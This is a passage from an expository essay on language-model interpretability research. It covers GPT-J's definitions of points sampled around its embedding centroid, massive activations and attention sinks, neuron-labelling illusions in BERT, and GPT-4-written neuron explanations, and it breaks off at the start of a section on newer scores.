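He came to this through work on spelling, where he had found 26 directions in the embedding space, one per letter, that indicate a token's first letter. By subtracting some of the direction for a word's first letter from the word's embedding, he could make GPT-J misreport that letter while still defining the word correctly. When he subtracted more from the embedding of " hatred", the definition changed from "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility" to "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Moving word embeddings in random directions had the same effect, and the same few themes recurred. So he began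 sampling empty points directly instead of starting from words.

### The sampling scheme and the layers

Write c for the average of the token embeddings, which Watkins calls the centroid. Each test vector has the form

x = c + r·u

where u is a random direction of length 1 and r is the distance from c. Watkins used 112 distances between 0.018 and about 22,000, each 13% longer than the one before, and drew 100 directions at each. (That makes 11,200 definitions, though the post also gives a total of 6,000.) About 95% of real tokens lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from c, so nearly all the test distances were much shorter or much longer than a token's.

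He put each vector in place of the word in the prompt "A typical definition of 'X' is", added an opening quotation mark, and let GPT-J continue at temperature 0. The definitions changed with distance:

| Distance from c | Typical definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| 0.5 | a member of a group or organisation |
| About 1 | mostly group membership, with some authority, states of being and ability to do things |
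| Just above 1 | also religious orders, royalty, outcasts, landscape and holes; animals from about 1.2 |
| 2 to 200 | small things, often round, flat or sharp; metal, cloth, stone and wood; most varied at 5 to 10 |
| Above 500 | a member of a group with some common characteristic |

Watkins tentatively called this a primitive ontology, meaning a scheme of the basic kinds of things that exist, arranged in layers around the centroid. The many groups reminded him of set theory, and the near absence of modern technology reminded him of a small child's picture book. He wrote that he had no idea what it meant and asked readers for explanations.

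### Choices that shaped the pattern

Readers first discussed the post's claim that the tokens lie where two hollow spheres cross, one around the origin and one around c. A commenter generated 10,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions around an arbitrary centre and got the same two spheres. In so many dimensions, the squared distance from any reference point is a sum of many small independent terms and hardly varies, so a single cloud of points looks like a shell wherever one measures from. Watkins accepted this and added a note to the post. The commenter's explanation does not account for the layers of definitions, which concern what GPT-J writes rather than where its tokens are.

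The same geometry does explain why random points at a token's usual distance don't produce ordinary words. The cosine between a random direction and the direction of a given token is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, and the highest cosine among all 50,257 tokens is still only about 0.07. A random point at distance 1 from c is therefore closer to c than to the nearest ordinary token, which is about √(2 − 2 × 0.07) ≈ 1.36 away. Watkins later drew 1,000 new points at distances between 0.9 and 1.1 from c, and 63% of the definitions were about membership.

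Watkins also tried two other prompts at 18 distances, and the wording affected the definitions. With "According to the dictionary, 'X' means", about 90% of the definitions at distance 0.1 were "'to be' or 'to become'", and people and groups no longer appeared. With the *Oxford English Dictionary* in the prompt, 95% were "'to be' or 'to have'". Farther out, all three prompts gave similar themes. The innermost definitions are therefore generic under all three prompts, but their subject depends on the wording, because "X means" tends to be followed by a verb and "a definition of X is" by a noun.

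Always choosing the most likely token makes the model's output look more uniform than its probabilities are. Suppose that 8% of definitions begin with "a person" and no other opening accounts for more than 1%. At temperature 0 the model will write "a person" every time, although 92% of the probability is on other openings. A commenter argued that long, oddly specific phrases can arise the same way, since each word is the obvious one after the last even if the whole phrase is rare.

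The layers also depended on Watkins's choice to measure distance from c. When he sampled around the origin instead, he found no coherent layers. At the origin, GPT-J gave the usual "member of a group" definition, but at points only 0.05 away its definitions were as varied as those 1.7 from c. Moving that far from the origin changes the distance from c only from 1.718 to 1.719, so an ontology layered by that distance can't explain the sudden variety.

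Finally, Watkins chose the themes after reading the outputs, then counted them with lists of keywords. Some keywords, such as " sin ", have spaces around them, which suggests that the search also matched text inside longer words. If so, "land" on the landscape list also counted every mention of England, and "king" on the royal list counted "making" and "striking". In the later batch of 1,000 points, only eight definitions fell outside the existing themes. This is some evidence that the list was fairly complete, but few definitions were likely to fall outside categories as broad as "contains the word *member*".

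### The layer normalisation objection

Several readers objected that Watkins had ignored layer normalisation. Write x̄ for x minus the mean of its coordinates, and d for the number of dimensions. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

LN(x) = g ⊙ (√d · x̄ / |x̄|) + b

where g and b are learned constants and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. If one multiplies x by a positive number s, then s cancels, so LN(s·x) = LN(x). It follows that

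LN(c + r·u) → LN(c) as r → 0

LN(c + r·u) = LN(u + c/r) → LN(u) as r → ∞

A point close to the centroid looks like the centroid itself, and a very distant point looks like its random direction alone. Since u is nearly at right angles to c, and c has length 1.718, the angle θ between the test vector and c satisfies tan θ = r/1.718:

| r | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
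| Angle from c | 3° | 16° | 30° | 49° | 71° | 80° | 89° | 89.9° |

This explains the inner layers. At distance 0.1, all hundred points give the first block almost the same input, so they get the same definition. It also explains the jump near the origin, because normalisation magnifies short vectors, so a step of 0.05 can greatly change the first block's input.

It doesn't account for the outer layers. Between distances 100 and 1,000, the direction of the first block's input changes by less than one degree, yet the definitions lose most of their variety. *Mapping the semantic void II* (Watkins, 2024) shows this more clearly because it holds the direction fixed, moving each of ten real words along the straight line from c through its embedding. GPT-J defined " broccoli" as some kind of vegetable or plant at distances from about 0.53 to 145 from c. Below that range, the definition was a member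 of the British royal family and then, closer to c, a member of some group. Above 145, it was again a member of a group. Definitions of the other words became generic at similar distances, about 126 for " transistor" and 227 for " trumpet".

The missing piece is that normalisation changes only a block's input. The residual stream keeps the original vector at its full length, so after k blocks the vector at that position is

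c + r·u + B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₖ

where Bᵢ is the output of block i. The outputs have limited size, because the blocks' inputs always have about the same length. If r is far larger than their sum, then the next normalisation again returns almost exactly LN(u), and whatever the blocks have added at that position is lost.

A commenter on one of the follow-up posts suggested how a huge embedding could lead to a generic answer, but had not checked the explanation. An early attention head might mark the position as the word to be defined, and a later head might use that mark to retrieve the word's meaning. A huge embedding could obscure the mark, so the later head would retrieve nothing.

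Experiments on another model support the idea that a vector's raw length matters as well as its direction. *Self-explaining SAE features* (Kharlapenko et al., 2024), which cites Watkins's method as an earlier version of its own, inserted vectors of many different lengths into Gemma 2B and asked what the word "X" meant. The vectors were features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that breaks activations down into simpler parts. Short vectors produced contradictory explanations, and long ones produced explanations vague enough to fit almost any word.

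### The empty string

Watkins found the objection plausible until he asked GPT-J for a typical definition of '', with nothing between the quotation marks. GPT-J again defined it as a person who is a member of a group. GPT-4's base model, which a colleague had access to, gave "A person who is not a member of the clergy". These prompts contain only ordinary tokens, so no vector has an unusual length. Watkins concluded in *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024) that the result rules out any central role for layer normalisation.

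The result shows that GPT-J can produce the generic answer without an abnormal vector, though normalisation may still determine the distances at which that answer appears. The result is at least as big a problem for the ontology, because the empty string has no location in the space. If the model gives the same answer with no vector and with a vector at c, the answer need not describe c. It may be what GPT-J writes when the prompt asks for a definition and supplies no usable word. Watkins came close to this reading when he compared the model to someone guessing the definition of a word they can't see or hear.

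The more colourful themes may also be default answers. When asked to define the empty string, with a little randomness in sampling, GPT-4's base model described small round pieces of metal. With other wordings of the prompt, it wrote "to make a hole in something". Watkins had also asked GPT-3 to define glitch tokens, and took answers such as "A person who is not a Jew" for " davidjl" as a sign that GPT-3's embedding space had similar layers. Default answers would explain these as well, since a token that rarely appeared in training gives the model little information about what to define.

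*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) describes a general tendency of this kind. The researchers trained networks on eight datasets, one of them text, and tested them on inputs less and less like the training data. The outputs usually drifted towards one constant answer, often close to the best answer possible without using the input. In the networks they examined, the signal from unfamiliar inputs shrank from layer to layer until learned constants dominated the result. These networks sorted inputs into classes or predicted numbers, so for GPT-J this is only an analogy. To test it, one could put thousands of real words into Watkins's prompt, average GPT-J's next-token probabilities over them, and compare this average with the probabilities at c, at distance 1,000 and for the empty string. Close agreement would be evidence that GPT-J falls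 back on a default answer. The posts don't report this comparison.

### Agreement across sixteen models

Watkins repeated the experiment on fifteen more open base models: two sizes of GPT-2, seven of Pythia, four versions of OpenLLaMA, Mistral 7B and StableLM 3B. He drew 50 points at each of about fifteen distances, and adjusted the distances for models whose tokens lie closer together or farther apart.

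Definitions about group membership appeared in all sixteen models. Ten models defined a point at some distance as a person outside the Church of England, and nine as a person outside the clergy. Eight gave the same definition, word for word, about people who don't belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and two Pythia models also gave it for the empty string. The outermost layer was less universal, since both GPT-2 models and the three largest Pythia models produced garbage at long distances. The layers were not clearly separated in GPT-J, where definitions about people outside the clergy appeared at distances from 1.25 to 10,000.

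The agreement shows that the pattern isn't a quirk of GPT-J's training run or tokeniser, since the OpenLLaMA models and Mistral use a different vocabulary, of 32,000 tokens. It is much weaker evidence that language models share a hidden way of organising the world. GPT-J and the Pythia models were trained on versions of the same dataset, the Pile, and the other developers also relied heavily on English web text. All sixteen models got the same prompt and temperature. Models trained on many of the same dictionary entries should make similar guesses about an unknown entry, so the sixteen results aren't independent confirmations.

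Watkins doubted that training text could explain the details. He thought it should contain far more about Catholics than Anglicans, and more about American parties than communist ones. But the definition depends on which words follow "a person who is not a member of the", and the overall amount of text about each group is a poor guide to that. The commenter who blamed low temperature pointed out that "member of the Communist Party" was a stock phrase of the McCarthy era, and that the Latter-day Saints ask people to use their church's full name. This account fits one of Watkins's own tests, in which he gave GPT-4's base model the definition as far as the word "Church". Over 30% of the continuations named the Latter-day Saints, and almost all the rest named the Church of England. A direct check would be to search the Pile for the phrase and count which words follow it.

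Another commenter tried the empty string on cosmo-1b, a model trained mostly on text generated by other models. The single completion was "the set of all functions from X to Y", which is what one would expect if the default depends on the training data.

Watkins said he was freely associating and not seriously proposing that the models had a medieval world view. Some of his associations could not be tested anyway. He suspected that the definitions that mentioned communist parties and small round things were really about something else, but no definition could count against that idea unless someone said what the something else was.

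### Controls that would separate the explanations

Anyone with the weights can reproduce the definition at c, the generic answers close to it and far from it, and the long stretch over which " broccoli" keeps its meaning. The interpretation begins when one treats these outputs as a map of GPT-J's concepts, with distance from c as a meaningful coordinate. Several controls bear on that step:

| Control | What it tests | Status |
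|---|---|---|
| Other prompts | whether the themes depend on the wording | done; the innermost theme changed |
| Empty string | whether the generic answer needs a location | done; it doesn't |
| One direction at many distances | the effect of distance alone | done for ten real words |
| Rescaling the whole vector | raw length apart from direction | not reported |
| Random points that resemble real tokens | whether emptiness matters, or only odd directions | not reported |
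| Temperature 1 | whether low temperature creates the uniformity | not reported for GPT-J |
| Themes and search terms fixed beforehand | whether the layers survive an independent count | not reported |
| Models trained on very different text | whether the default comes from the data | one completion |

The easiest of the missing tests would be to rescale the vector. In Watkins's scheme, increasing r changes both the direction and the length of c + r·u. Multiplying the whole vector by 10 changes only its length and leaves the first block's input unchanged. If the definition stays the same, it depends on the direction. If it becomes generic, the cause is the raw vector in the residual stream.

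Choosing random points that resemble tokens takes more care. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), a study of reasoning, draws random vectors whose entries have the same average and spread as a real embedding table's. For Watkins's question, one would also want to match the correlations between coordinates, because real token embeddings aren't spread equally in all directions.

Newer studies of injected vectors do include random controls. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether three models could tell where in a prompt a concept had been injected. With random vectors of matching size, the models were right in 0.84%, 6.71% and 0% of trials, far less often than with real concepts, so size alone did not explain the ability. *Many Are My Names* (2026) pushed a model's activations in 50 random directions at each of three layers, and 40% to 72% of these had an effect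 clear enough to pass the study's filter. Some produced concepts such as "Burdens" or "Simplification". Finding a recognisable theme at a given place is therefore not enough to show that the model keeps a concept there.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows why every such study needs a control like the empty string. The paper examines methods that feed one model's activations to a second model, often a copy of the first, and ask the second model about them. On a set of factual questions, Llama 3 answered 64% correctly with the best of these methods, and also 64% when it had the original text instead of the activations.

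Definitions of some vectors can be checked. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) asked Llama models to define SAE features, using a prompt much like Watkins's. One feature responds to code that handles events such as mouse clicks. Depending on the length of the inserted vector, the model defined it as "a small hill or mound of earth", an alarm or a formal meeting. Pepper and colleagues then had the model write short texts to fit each definition and counted how many activated the feature. The hill definition scored 0%. They then trained a simple correction that rescales each vector and adds a constant vector. With this correction, the model described the feature as event-handling code, and the description scored 98–100%. Watkins's random points can't be scored this way because no text is known to activate them.

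## Unusually large numbers in weights and activations

Watkins made his abnormal vectors by hand, but models also compute very abnormal vectors when processing ordinary text. Researchers first noticed these vectors in plots and needed several years of experiments to learn what they do.

### A survey of GPT-2

Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) is a broad survey of the GPT-2 family, meant to come before the study of any one phenomenon. It plots easily collected statistics, including histograms of weights, activations and gradients, and the singular values of weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. The researchers hoped these statistics would narrow down what could be going on inside a network, give theorists something to explain, and reveal oddities worth a closer look, but they didn't regard the statistics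 as explanations.

Most of the histograms looked like bell curves. The singular values followed a power law, and so did token statistics from a large text sample, so the researchers suggested that the weights mirror the data. Oddly, a few dimensions of the residual stream had values far outside the bell curve. An animation of GPT-2 small showed two of these as steady stripes across tokens and layers. Setting outliers to zero made predictions much worse, and the researchers didn't know why. They guessed that the outliers might be a numerical accident, a kind of bias or normalisation, spare dimensions for scratch values, or an important part of the computation.

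A reader objected that the weights had heavier tails than a bell curve, and Conjecture agreed in a sequel, *Basic facts about language models during training*. The sequel followed five Pythia models through 142 checkpoints each. Activation outliers grew quickly early in training, peaked and then slowly declined. They were absent from the first layers, large in the middle layers and almost gone in the last layers. Conjecture took this orderly pattern as a sign that the outliers had a function, but also suspected they were a side effect of combining layer normalisation with Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each parameter's updates separately. Conjecture's *Addendum* reports almost the same patterns in Pythia models trained with and without duplicate documents. The researchers judged the similarity by eye, and all the models shared one architecture.

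### Distorted similarity scores

Timkey and van Schijndel had already shown that a few large dimensions can spoil a common measurement, in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021). Researchers often compare two activation vectors by their cosine, which is a sum with one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ u(i) v(i) / (|u| |v|)

Suppose u = (50, 1, 2, 2), so that the first coordinate is far larger than the rest. The table compares u with four other vectors.

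| v | First coordinate's term | Sum of the other terms | Cosine | Cosine without the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 1, 2, 2) | 0.9964 | 0.0036 | 1.0000 | 1 |
| (50, −2, −1, 2) | 0.9964 | 0 | 0.9964 | 0 |
| (50, −1, −2, −2) | 0.9964 | −0.0036 | 0.9928 | −1 |
| (5, 1, 2, 2) | 0.8560 | 0.0308 | 0.8868 | 1 |

The first three cosines are almost equal, although the remaining coordinates range from identical to opposite. The fourth vector differs from u only in the large coordinate and has the lowest cosine.

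Timkey and van Schijndel found this pattern in GPT-2 and three other models of the same width. In GPT-2's last layer, random pairs of tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.885, and three of the 768 dimensions contributed 97% of it. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed 99% or more. That dimension averaged 180 in the final layer, while the others averaged about −0.08.

Earlier researchers had concluded from cosines that late layers represent all words as nearly alike and lose much of their meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel standardised each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The scores then agreed better with people's ratings of word similarity in almost every layer, and the late layers did about as well as the middle ones. The apparent loss of meaning was an artefact of the measure. (Large dimensions also misled a comparison of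 tools for reading words from GPT-2's middle layers, discussed below.)

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied single values instead of whole dimensions. It called an activation massive if its size was above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median size in the hidden state, which is the set of residual-stream vectors for all tokens at one layer. The table gives the sizes of these activations in three open-weight models.

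| Model | Largest | Second | Third | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,014.5 | 0.3 |

In LLaMA2-7B, these values occurred only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly in layer 2 and hardly changed until layer 30. They differ from the "outlier features" other researchers had described, which are dimensions with fairly large values at many tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which were massive dimensions. Conjecture's animation probably showed something different too. It covered only the first 64 dimensions of GPT-2 small, and *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) locates that model's massive activations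 in dimensions 138, 378 and 447.

Sun and colleagues then changed the massive activations at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the computation proceed. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five sets of questions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

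| Intervention | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the massive activations to zero made both models do no better than guessing. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did not hurt their performance.

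Zeroing a massive activation also changes how the model normalises the rest of the vector, so the collapse doesn't prove that massive activations carry information. For example, a vector with one coordinate of 2,600 and 4,095 coordinates of size 0.3 has a root mean square of about 40.6, so normalisation shrinks the small coordinates to 0.0074. Setting the large coordinate to zero lowers the root mean square to 0.3, and the small coordinates then normalise to 1, which is 135 times as large. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant dimensions from GPT-2's late layers by zeroing the constants that layer normalisation applies to those dimensions after rescaling. This leaves the other coordinates unchanged, which may be why they saw so little effect.

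Setting the massive activations to their mean is more informative, because it removes everything that depends on the input but keeps the vector's length. The models worked as before, so these activations are constants, which supports Conjecture's guess about a bias. The result did not explain what the models use the constants for.

### Attention sinks

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. In each head, learned matrices turn the normalised vector at every position into a query q, a key k and a value v. The head's output at position i is a weighted sum of the values up to that position:

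output(i) = Σ a(i, j) v(j)

The attention weights a(i, j) come from applying softmax to the scores q(i) · k(j) / √d for all positions j up to i, where d is the number of coordinates in a key. For each i, they add up to 1. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that gets a large share of this weight from many positions regardless of its meaning. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that on a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the marker that opens the text.

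In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations from layer 3 onwards, just after those activations appear. Normalisation explains how the activations can lead to this concentration. After normalisation, a vector with two huge coordinates is practically zero everywhere else, so it yields nearly the same key and value whatever the token was. A head can learn queries that match this fixed key, and it then adds nearly the same vector at every later position, as a bias term would. To test this account, Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with one extra learned key and value in each head. It performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and had no massive activations.

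Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (the first author is a different Sun), traced how the first token gets its large values. That token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. This turns its vector towards a direction that an early MLP greatly amplifies. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary entries produced massive activations when placed first. The few exceptions across the models tested were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values, much like the under-trained tokens that GPT models could not repeat.

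### A proof that some tasks require a sink

Because its attention weights must add up to 1, a head cannot ignore its input. It can still output almost nothing if it puts its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that this is the only solution for one kind of task.

In the task, a sequence starts with an opening marker with no content. One later token, at a random position, is flagged as the trigger. All tokens after the marker have random content drawn from a continuous distribution of bounded density. The model must output zero at every position except the trigger, where it must output the average of the tokens after the marker, up to and including the trigger. Ran-Milo considers models made only of softmax attention, without MLPs, and measures their largest error over all inputs.

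The theorem covers a single layer with one head. For any ε and δ above zero, there is an error level η such that if the model's worst error is at most η, then with probability at least 1 − δ it puts a weight of at least 1 − ε on the opening marker at *every* non-trigger position.

The proof is by contradiction and starts from the assumption that a noticeable share of the attention weight stays on ordinary tokens even as the error approaches zero. The output at those positions must be nearly zero, so the matrix that produces the values has to map many different tokens to nearly zero. If two sequences differ only in one such token, and the trigger comes right after it, their correct averages differ. But the model gives almost the same output for both, so its error cannot be close to zero.

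With several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task perfectly without a sink by replacing softmax attention with ReLU attention, whose weights can all be zero. As the theorems predict, small trained softmax models developed sinks, though not in every head of the deeper models, and small trained ReLU models did not.

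The theorem applies to real language models only to the extent that their heads do something similar. Barbero and colleagues describe one that does, a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the opening marker. The marker has the shortest value vector in their example, so the head changes the residual stream very little by default.

### Separating large values from sinks

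Anyone with an open-weight model can find its massive activations by running one prompt and sorting the activations by size. Nobody disputes these measurements, but they could not show whether the large values are necessary for sinks, because the two nearly always occur together. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* separates them by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. In the table, the sink ratio is the share of heads whose average attention to the sink exceeds a set threshold.

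| Training variant | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Learned gates that can shut off each channel of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Trained to predict only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

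Sinks persisted in two variants with much smaller activations, while the last variant had enormous activations and few sinks. Perplexity hardly changed. A trained LLaMA2's performance collapses without its massive activations, but a model trained differently does not need them. The result for gates fits Ran-Milo's argument, since a gate lets a head output nothing without a sink.

Li's interventions on trained models show that the connection between massive activations and attention sinks depends on the model. When Li held the three massive dimensions at fixed values throughout the network, the share of attention on the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama-3-8B, stayed at 0.55 in GPT-2, and rose from 0.640 to 0.713 in Pythia-410m. The prediction loss more than doubled in all three models, while fixing random dimensions had little effect. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the damage cannot come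 from losing the sink, because the sink remained. Li used only eight sequences, and fixing whole dimensions at every layer is a much cruder change than the one Sun and colleagues made.

These results limit the account in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), which attributes sinks to massive activations rather than softmax. These activations make the first token's representation nearly constant. Sinks may well arise this way in Llama-3-8B, but other models can evidently form them differently. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points to the optimiser rather than the architecture as the source of the large values, which partly supports Conjecture's suspicion about Adam.

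Researchers have also proposed different purposes for sinks. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks stop information from different tokens from mixing too much as it passes through many layers. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens' representations if they had removed the opening marker. They expected longer training contexts to produce stronger sinks, and report that their training runs confirmed this. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, however, reports that raising the maximum context from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased the sink ratio only from 42.1% to 46.0%, and that leaving the early positions out of training nearly eliminated sinks. It concludes that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words.

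Different attention heads may use sinks for different purposes. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) show that a head that does nothing can have the same attention map as a head that sends the same information to every position. The sink's value vector is close to zero in the head that does nothing and of ordinary length in the other. They found both kinds of head in image models and confirmed the difference by replacing the sinks' values. In an open-weight language model, anyone can measure these vectors for each head.

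## Neurons whose meaning changes with the text used to study them

Researchers usually guess what a neuron or direction is for by looking at the text that gives it the highest values. They run a large text collection through the model, sort the passages by the value of that neuron or direction, and read the top ten or twenty. If these passages have something in common, the researchers name the neuron after it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the name can depend on the choice of text collection.

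### One neuron, three descriptions

BERT is an open-weight model that Google released in 2018. It fills in missing words using the text on both sides instead of predicting the next word. Every input begins with a special marker, and researchers often use the last layer's vector at this marker as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google used this vector from the standard BERT-base model to represent each sentence. They called each of the vector's 768 coordinates a neuron, so these are not the MLP neurons described earlier for GPT-2.

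The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 activated most strongly on those about what a song means. Among the question-answering passages, it activated most strongly on sentences that began with a date and reported an event, and in the novels, on sentences where characters took something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

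To see how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set was either the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. Two people judged each set, knowing which collection the sentences came from but not how they had been chosen. A pattern had to cover at least three sentences to count.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
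|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The top sentences had more in common than random ones. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern is no evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent something. The paper reports an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. It doesn't give the share of neurons whose meaning changed, and that share can't be worked out from the average because one set can show several patterns. The average also seems to rest on few neurons, since 25 sets spread over four collections is about six per collection.

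Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion partly by geometry. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, and a linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. The sentences that score highest along a direction therefore come from a different region in each collection. Within a region, sentences with similar vectors tend to have similar meanings, and the sentences farthest out in a direction are often neighbours, so they share a topic even if that topic does not become steadily more common along the direction. The researchers tested this by scoring how closely the top sentences resembled their nearest neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.026 for directions with a visible pattern and 0.010 for those without one. The difference fits the explanation, but both scores are so low that this local similarity may not be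 the main cause.

The annotators were another source of error, as one reported 0.56 patterns per direction on average and another 1.6. A few odd sentences also recurred across neurons' top-ten lists, much like the tokens near GPT-J's centroids. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and a question about a Dr. Dre lyric appeared on 56 neurons' lists. The illusion persisted without these outliers.

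BERT does have some directions with a stable meaning, though the top-ten lists did not show them. The researchers sorted each collection by a neuron's value, divided it into fifths, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. In any one collection, 23–30% of neuron–word pairs had such a trend. About 1.6% had the same trend in all four collections, compared with only about 0.06% expected from multiplying the separate rates as if the collections were unrelated.

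The problem also occurs in a model newer than BERT. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* cites a "refusal" feature that researchers identified in that model from chat data, but the feature failed to generalise when they gave the model ordinary web text.

### A label that fits only the top ten

A label can also fail within a single collection. Suppose a researcher runs a million passages through a model and finds that one neuron is active on 50,000 of them. The top ten are all recipes, so the researcher labels the neuron "recipes". A count over the whole range gives a different picture:

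| Activation | Passages | Recipes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 9 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 6 to 9 | 990 | 495 | 50% |
| 3 to 6 | 9,000 | 900 | 10% |
| 0 to 3 | 40,000 | 800 | 2% |

Only 2,205 of the 50,000 passages (4.4%) are recipes. The others include furniture instructions, software guides and first-aid leaflets. In this example the neuron responds to commands, and more strongly when there are also quantities. Recipes are full of both, so the passages that produce the strongest responses are all recipes.

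A neuron's weaker activations can also affect a network's output, so a label based only on its strongest activations can be incomplete. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this in ResNet-50, an image classifier, by setting each neuron to zero and recording how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The 15 images that activated a neuron most accounted for an average of 0.26% of its total effect, and the top tenth of images for 31%. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dog-like animals, and no broader label would cover both. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, report that in language models, too, different concepts tend to occupy different ranges of the same neuron's activation.

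### Explanations written by GPT-4

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, far more than people can label by hand. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* handed the job to GPT-4. The method has three steps. First, GPT-4 reads a few excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation. Then GPT-4 sees only that explanation and some new excerpts, and predicts the activation at each token. This is the simulation. Finally, a program computes the correlation between the true activations a and the predicted ones p over all tokens t:

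score = Σ (a(t) − ā)(p(t) − p̄) / √( Σ (a(t) − ā)² · Σ (p(t) − p̄)² )

where ā and p̄ are averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron, and a score near 0 means they are useless. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's. OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring explanation might fail on unusual text, because it only describes a correlation.

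*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how a bad explanation can get a perfect score. The scoring uses ten excerpts, five that strongly activate the neuron and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of catching the mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

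Huang and colleagues therefore tested each explanation. They took 300 of the neurons with scores of at least 0.8, and had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words and phrases that fitted each explanation. The neuron was active on 64% of these. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, and the explanation covered 50% of them. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence and active in another about Philadelphia. Explanations assigned to neurons at random did far worse, so GPT-4's explanations did carry some information about the neurons. The test counts any activation above zero, so an explanation that correctly describes a neuron's strong activations scores lower for every weak one it misses.

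They next used swaps, like the one between France and Italy, to test whether the model uses these neurons as the explanations suggest. If a neuron represents the year, inserting its value from "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They ran these swaps on groups of neurons for numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's explanations worked no better than choosing them at random, and only the explanations about numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons by how well their measured activations matched the concept worked much better than either method, so the explanations had missed useful neurons. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task they tried, but this is better evidence that these models spread information across many neurons than that GPT-4's explanations are wrong.

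### Newer scores and what they measure

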